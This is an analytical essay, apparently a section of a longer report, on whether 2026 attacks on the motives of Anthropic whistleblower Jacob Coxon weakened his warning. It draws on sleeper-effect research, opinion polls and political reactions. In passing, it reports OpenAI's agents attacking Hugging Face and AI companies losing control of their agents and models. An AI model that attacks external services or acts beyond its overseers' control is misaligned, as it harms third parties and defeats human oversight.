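Readers can often reasonably treat a journalist's question as weak evidence, since journalists usually have reasons for what they ask. That inference doesn't hold when the journalist is only repeating someone else's suspicion.

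Innuendo may also affect some people more than others. Before Nyhan and Reifler tested ways of correcting innuendo about a fictional Alaskan state senator, they asked participants how crooked they thought the people running the government were. They used the answers to spread cynics evenly across the experimental groups. An experiment about AI researchers would need similar questions about AI companies and effective altruism, since people who already distrust either might readily suspect a plot.

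### Does suspicion fade before the warning does?

During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues showed American soldiers a propaganda film. Its effect on their opinions was larger after nine weeks than after five days, a delayed increase that the researchers called a *sleeper effect*. Hovland and Weiss (1951) described a possible explanation in which viewers discounted the message at first because they suspected the motives behind the film, but later remembered the message without the suspicion. If this also happens with safety researchers who leave AI companies, attacking their motives may only delay the effect of their warnings.

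Hovland and Weiss then ran experiments with trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. Participants could still remember an untrustworthy source weeks later, so forgetting the source could not be the explanation. The researchers proposed that people remember both the source and the message but stop connecting them.

In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) combined 72 sets of results from experiments like these. They measured attitude change in standard deviations, where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as moderate. People who had a reason to distrust a message became more persuaded over time, by 0.08. The attitudes of people who had seen no message rose by the same amount, so on average there was no sign that the distrusted messages had become more persuasive. The effect of messages from credible sources fell by 0.21 over the same period. The gap between trusted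 and distrusted messages therefore narrowed mainly because the trusted ones became less persuasive.

However, when people learned of the reason for distrust after reading the message, and had been able and motivated to think about what it said, persuasion rose by about 0.25, significantly more than among people who saw no message. *The continued influence effect and situation models* proposes that the order could matter because people who already know a source is doubtful may build that doubt into their understanding of what happened. Those who find out later may store the doubt separately, and its connection to that understanding can decay.

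Many people read Coxon's announcement on 8 September, the day before Thayer's thread appeared. If they thought carefully about it, their suspicion might fade before their memory of the warning did. Others first heard of him from PJ Media or *All-In*, which presented his warning together with reasons to distrust it. There is much less reason to expect their suspicion to fade first.

Kumkale and Albarracín also found that distrust seldom cancelled a message's effect, even at the start. In the 26 data sets that allowed the comparison, people who had a reason to doubt the source were still 0.19 standard deviations more persuaded than people who had not seen the message. Only one data set showed them less persuaded, and only negligibly. This roughly fits the logic of discounting, but it does not show that participants discounted by the right amount, since nobody had worked out how reliable each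 source was.

The evidence for a sleeper effect has several weaknesses. University students made up 88 percent of the samples. A typical experiment had only 27 people in the group that was given the reason for distrust, too few to detect a small effect reliably. A 1973 review judged the effect so unreliable that it recommended giving up the search. The later analysis makes a good case that the effect appears under particular conditions, but it doesn't justify assuming that suspicion of Coxon will wear off by itself.

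Albarracín and Kumkale (2016) described a sleeper effect in which weak messages from credible sources became more persuasive over time. Sharma's letter might be an example if people remember that a senior Anthropic researcher said the world was in peril and forget how little he explained.

*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports that warnings about fake news stories helped people briefly before partisan bias returned. Readers who forget the arguments about Coxon's motives may similarly return to their political side's position on AI, which will not always match what he said.

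### Applying the results to AI researchers

Coxon, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner can answer an accusation, publish documents or ask colleagues to support them, which Martinez, Wilson and Jim H. could not do. Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon, giving readers a reason to believe part of the warning, while participants in the foot-powder experiment had no such reason. Barnes and colleagues also presented their accusations as established facts, whereas Coxon and others disputed several of Thayer's. Laboratory results might therefore overstate the damage from a doubtful allegation.

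Repetition, however, could make a sleeper effect less likely. Participants in these experiments typically saw an allegation once, but people who follow AI news saw the claims about Coxon for weeks. Each repetition could renew the connection between his warning and the reasons to distrust it, but it could also remind people of the warning itself. Experiments with a single exposure cannot show which effect would be larger.

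Most of the experiments also involved one speaker at a time, but a person who stops trusting Coxon can turn to Dario Amodei, who largely agreed with him, or to Jensen Huang, who did not. An allegation against Coxon might therefore change whom people listen to without changing what they believe about AI. Strong party loyalties could matter more than the allegation or the speaker, and the studies of foot powder and campus pornography gave participants few cues about party.

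In an experiment closer to these cases, researchers would show people the same report from a former AI employee and vary only whether he was said to want revenge, expect a reward, or be trying to protect the public. They would ask how likely the report was to be true, separately from what people thought of the employee, and ask again some weeks later. They would also need to test ideology separately from money. In the experiments by Wood and by Barnes and colleagues, a financial interest lowered belief more clearly than known opinions did, but the evidence that Coxon was motivated by ideology is much better than the evidence that anyone paid him.

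## Did the attributions reduce the credibility of real departures?

To learn whether the attacks on Jacob Coxon's motives made people believe him less, researchers would have to poll people before and after they heard the attacks, or compare people who heard them with people who did not. Ideally, they would choose at random who hears the attacks, because the two groups would otherwise differ in other ways. For example, someone who learned about Coxon from the *All-In* podcast probably had different politics from someone who saw him on CNN.

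Nobody had time to measure how credible people found Coxon's announcement before critics attacked it. Parker Thayer did so on 9 September 2026, the day after it appeared, and Townhall published its doubts on 10 September. Politico's pollsters began asking Americans about AI on 13 September.

No published poll appears to have asked whether people trust former employees of AI companies. Pollsters ask about the companies' leaders instead, as in YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026), a question from 13 November. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, came closer by asking American adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. Repeating that question with former employees among the choices could show whether trust in them had changed, though not why.

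### What the autumn polls found

Politico's polling firm, Public First, surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Seventeen percent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Fifteen percent thought the risk was very small and 7 percent saw none, according to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?*

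The same poll comes closest to measuring motive attribution. Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that 26 percent thought AI leaders' warnings about the risk to humanity were a marketing stunt. That question was about executives who still run the companies. People who suspect Sam Altman of advertising might think better of someone who gave up their shares, or they might suspect everyone in the industry.

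In a four-day Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55 percent said that slowing AI development would be good and 13 percent said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

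All three polls came out before 24 September, when Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm had worked with Coxon. Later polls include Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an AP-NORC survey described in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

| Poll | Date | Respondents | Finding | Before or after Pirate Wires |
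|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Before |
| CBS News/YouGov | Published 18 September | Adults | Most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Before |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | 55% say a slowdown would be good | Before |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults | 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Published after; some interviews may be earlier |
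| Reuters/Ipsos | Early October | Voters | 62% fear losing control of AI | After |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Adults | 64% say AI is developing "too fast" | Published after; some interviews may be earlier |

Politico's 63 percent and Quinnipiac's 73 percent come from different questions, so the rise does not mean that the Pirate Wires report made people more afraid. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that AI could "potentially" threaten human survival, and it is easier to be somewhat concerned about a possible threat than to call the risk moderate.

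Comparisons are safer when a pollster repeats its own question. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 percent said that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest figure since the question began in March. If the August sample was about as large, chance could easily produce a 3-point change. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55 percent in its March poll, as reported in Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In early October, 62 percent of voters feared losing control of AI, roughly the same as in August 2025. These polls show no clear effect from Coxon's warning or the attacks on him.

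But a national poll could easily miss a real effect. Suppose that 40 percent of adults heard Coxon's warning and a tenth of them became worried about AI because of it, adding 4 points to national concern. If half of these people then heard about his supposed motives, and half of those changed their minds back, concern would fall by 1 point, undoing a quarter of his influence. Pollsters would need about 19,000 people in each of two polls to measure such a change to within a point.

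Many people may also never have heard the attacks. The Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 69 percent of Americans had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, but that figure does not show how many had heard about Coxon's scholarship or his publicist.

### People cared more about a danger they already believed in

Many Americans thought AI could end humanity before Coxon resigned, but few treated it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. In it, 27 percent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues.

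That second figure measures *salience*, or how important people consider an issue compared with others. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people and found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, though its importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the past year. By early autumn it ranked 22nd, about level with crime, according to David Shor, a Democratic pollster who runs the firm. In posts that thezvi reproduced, Shor said that AI's salience had grown as much in one week as in the previous year.

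Shor's figures fit the steadier polls if September's news made people pay more attention to a danger they already believed in. In that case, Coxon's credibility mattered less than his critics supposed, because much of the public did not need his word for it. The increased attention does not show that people trusted him, though. Every article about whether he was a plant also discussed AI and extinction, so the attacks might have lowered trust in Coxon while drawing more attention to his subject.

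### Other events in the same months

Coxon's resignation was one of several alarming pieces of news. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. The National reported that, the day before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI. Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower AI development on 12 September, the day before Politico's poll began. OpenAI also paused some of its training in August and again in late September. Any of these events could have raised concern while the attacks on Coxon were lowering it.

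The Hugging Face attack seems to have been especially persuasive. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and in August, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down to record their reaction while listening to a script. The first script cited warnings from Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk as a reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

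For the second round, the researchers replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had never heard of. They reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and said that participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering. But they had also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are too small to give reliable numbers. The project aimed to find messages that would win support for regulation, so the firm had no reason to dwell on failures. Still, if people respond more to an event than to a speaker, an allegation about the speaker's motives will do less damage once the event is widely known.

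Americans had also been growing hostile to AI for reasons unrelated to extinction, including worries about jobs, electricity bills and the environment. In May 2026, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* described graduates booing a speaker who praised the technology, and cited a Gallup survey in which only 18 percent of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about it. A separate Gallup survey found that attitudes had worsened in 2026 after improving for two years.

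Low trust in AI executives also complicates this question. A mid-May CBS News poll (2026) found that 78 percent of adults thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to gain more power. Quinnipiac reported in September that 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, Johnson (2026) wrote in October that most voters did not trust these leaders to decide in society's interest.

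Three-quarters of Americans distrusted AI leaders. This distrust might have helped Coxon, who was accusing the same executives of recklessness, but it might also have made people more willing to believe that his resignation was an advertisement for Anthropic. Only 26 percent called the executives' own warnings a marketing stunt, fewer than this distrust might suggest.

### Voters by party and country

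If Thayer's claim that the announcement was meant to help Democrats persuaded anyone, we would expect it to persuade Republicans first. In Politico's poll, 60 percent of Donald Trump's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters. In each group, 17 percent said that destruction was almost certain.

Harris's and Trump's voters disagreed more about what to do. Harris's voters preferred pausing development to continuing it by 58 percent to 28, and Trump's voters by 44 to 40. These figures would be surprising if most Republicans had concluded that Democrats invented the danger.

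The ten-point difference between the parties may not be a sign that the attacks had an effect, because conservatives in the July focus groups were already less impressed by warnings from AI executives than liberals were, more than a month before Coxon became publicly known. An August poll of Republicans that used Politico's wording would help show whether the difference existed before the attacks.

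Politico also commissioned a poll with the same questions in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the results, more than half the adults in each of the six countries, including the United States, saw at least a moderate risk. The share was close to two-thirds in the United States, France, Britain and Canada. Support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain, with the United States in between.

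Thayer's claims about Democrats and American donors probably reached fewer people in Britain or Canada than in the United States. If the claims had greatly reduced Americans' fear of AI, we might expect Americans to have been noticeably less afraid than Britons or Canadians, but they were not. This is only weak evidence, because the countries differ in many other ways and foreign newspapers also reported some of the attacks.

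### Lawmakers and officials

Politicians who already wanted to restrict AI used Coxon's resignation and seem not to have been deterred by the claims about him. Bernie Sanders cited him while promoting a bill to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reported that Sanders appeared with Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, at a forum in Washington on 15 September. The same day, Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen called for the country to "pump the brakes" until it had rules in place.

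Sanders's support is weak evidence of Coxon's credibility, because Sanders had already been working on the bill. Restrictions on AI were also popular without Coxon's influence. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI until it was proven safe. According to thezvi, Representative Greg Casar, who also reacted to the resignation, was already worried from reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

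Politicians who had not already taken a side would provide better evidence. Nate Soares, who co-wrote that book, told the magazine Intelligencer that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. He then went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six came through the room "frantically asking a bunch of questions". Soares is an advocate describing his own success, but his account is specific enough that people who were there could contradict it. Pirate Wires had linked him to the publicity around Coxon. If those lawmakers knew of the allegation, they still wanted his opinion.

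A Senate subcommittee on homeland security invited Daniel Kokotajlo to testify at a hearing on rogue AI agents around the start of October. Critics had already called him a doomer and questioned his part in publicising Coxon's post, but the senators heard him alongside the president of METR and the chief executive of Apollo Research, which both test AI models. An observer whose account thezvi reprinted said that all the senators clearly knew the details of the Hugging Face attack and wanted new laws and stricter liability for developers. The observer was openly delighted, and senators who attend a hearing on rogue AI are more likely than others to be worried about it.

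The Trump administration rejected the warnings before anyone questioned Coxon's motives. On 4 September, four days before Coxon resigned, Trump turned aside questions about safety and told reporters that the contest was "between China and us", The National reported. His officials had recently persuaded the G20 countries to support guidelines for lighter regulation. Trump later dismissed the fears about AI as a hoax, according to Interia. Calling them a hoax implies that the people giving the warnings are deceiving the public, which is itself a kind of motive attribution. But Trump already had a reason to reject the warnings, because he wanted to beat China to advanced AI, and he did not need to believe that Coxon was a plant.

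Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, relied on the developers' expertise and treated their alarm as sincere, which critics of the warnings wanted politicians to stop doing. Digi24 quotes her as saying that if the people developing the technology were clear about it, Europe should be too.

### Journalists and AI researchers

News organisations gave Coxon a great deal of airtime after critics had begun to attack him. CNN, CBS and Fox News all interviewed him, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Editors kept treating his warning as worth hearing, although an interview does not mean that the journalist believes the guest, as Bret Baier's question about third parties showed.

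Some reporters used his circumstances to make him more credible. Free Press Journal, relaying Axios, contrasted him with earlier researchers, especially at Google, who had resigned after years in the job and once their shares had vested. The National called his departure "all the more striking" because Anthropic had made responsibility part of its identity. Reuters, in reporting its September poll, described him as a researcher who had quit over the danger of AI and did not mention the claims about his motives. Conservative sites such as Townhall and RedState made those claims the main story, so readers could get very different impressions of him depending on the outlet.

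The first reactions from public figures also crossed political lines. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026), a Turkish report, quoted the investor Bill Ackman, who called the post concerning, and the former Democratic presidential candidate Andrew Yang. It also quoted Alex Berenson, a writer popular with many conservatives, who said no economic gain justified such a gamble. They were all responding to the original post, so their comments show how credible Coxon seemed at first, but not whether Thayer's research later changed anyone's mind.

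AI researchers had the least need to rely on Coxon's character, because they could compare his claims with what they knew. Colleagues at Anthropic called his thread "broadly accurate", according to paddo. Evan Hubinger's public agreement, which Stanciuc reported on 9 September, came before most of the attacks. People who agreed with Coxon had more reason to speak than colleagues who disagreed but wanted to avoid a public quarrel, so these replies don't show what most researchers thought of him. A survey could, especially if it had separate questions about his honesty and his forecast.

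### The response in 2024 and in 2026

Earlier departures attracted much less attention. In 2024 William Saunders told a Senate committee that he resigned from OpenAI because he had "lost faith" that the company would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. Jan Leike's accusations that year were at least as specific as Coxon's. By paddo's count, Coxon's announcement had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's.

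Critics questioned Coxon's motives far more persistently than they had questioned Leike's or Saunders's, yet he had the most influence of the three. This suggests that such attacks do not reliably destroy a warning's influence. It does not show that they helped him, because the attention largely came before the attacks. Thayer would have had little reason to investigate a resignation that nobody had noticed.

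Understanding AI has a simpler explanation for the difference, which is that by September 2026 people had spent a summer reading about companies that could not control their agents, and many already disliked data centre construction. Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter from Anthropic in February partly supports this, because it came before the summer's incidents and had no comparable effect, even though few people attacked his motives. But his letter was also much vaguer than Coxon's posts, so the timing may not be the whole reason.

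The political results differed less than the attention did. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the California bill that Kokotajlo and Saunders had supported. Two years later, Understanding AI said Congress was unlikely to pass any AI law before the new year, mainly because the House had just begun a seven-week recess. However, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. According to thezvi, both actions concerned hacking incidents or the loss of control over models. Those investigators will need company records, and the contents of those records don't depend on Coxon's motives.

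Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, drew a stronger conclusion from the autumn's events, writing that "the usual suspects are fighting back using the usual tactics, and experiencing diminishing returns". Taken literally, this means that each new attack achieves less than the one before. To test that, we would need to know how much the attacks on Leike or Kokotajlo achieved in 2024, and nobody measured that either. He does show that public concern and political interest grew while the attacks continued, but both might have grown faster without the attacks.

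He is also a partisan observer. He has argued for years that AI is dangerous, and wrote that he regretted not betting on a Democratic midterm victory right after Coxon resigned. A writer with his views hears more from people who are newly worried than from people who read Thayer's thread and stopped listening. But he acknowledged that most voters still cared little about AI, and he doubted that all of the encouraging shift in opinion would survive once pollsters allowed for that.

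His claim is most convincing about Washington, where Kokotajlo could still testify and Soares could still draw a full audience. There is less evidence that it holds for Republican voters, because no poll measured how many of them believed Coxon on 8 September and how many still did a month later.
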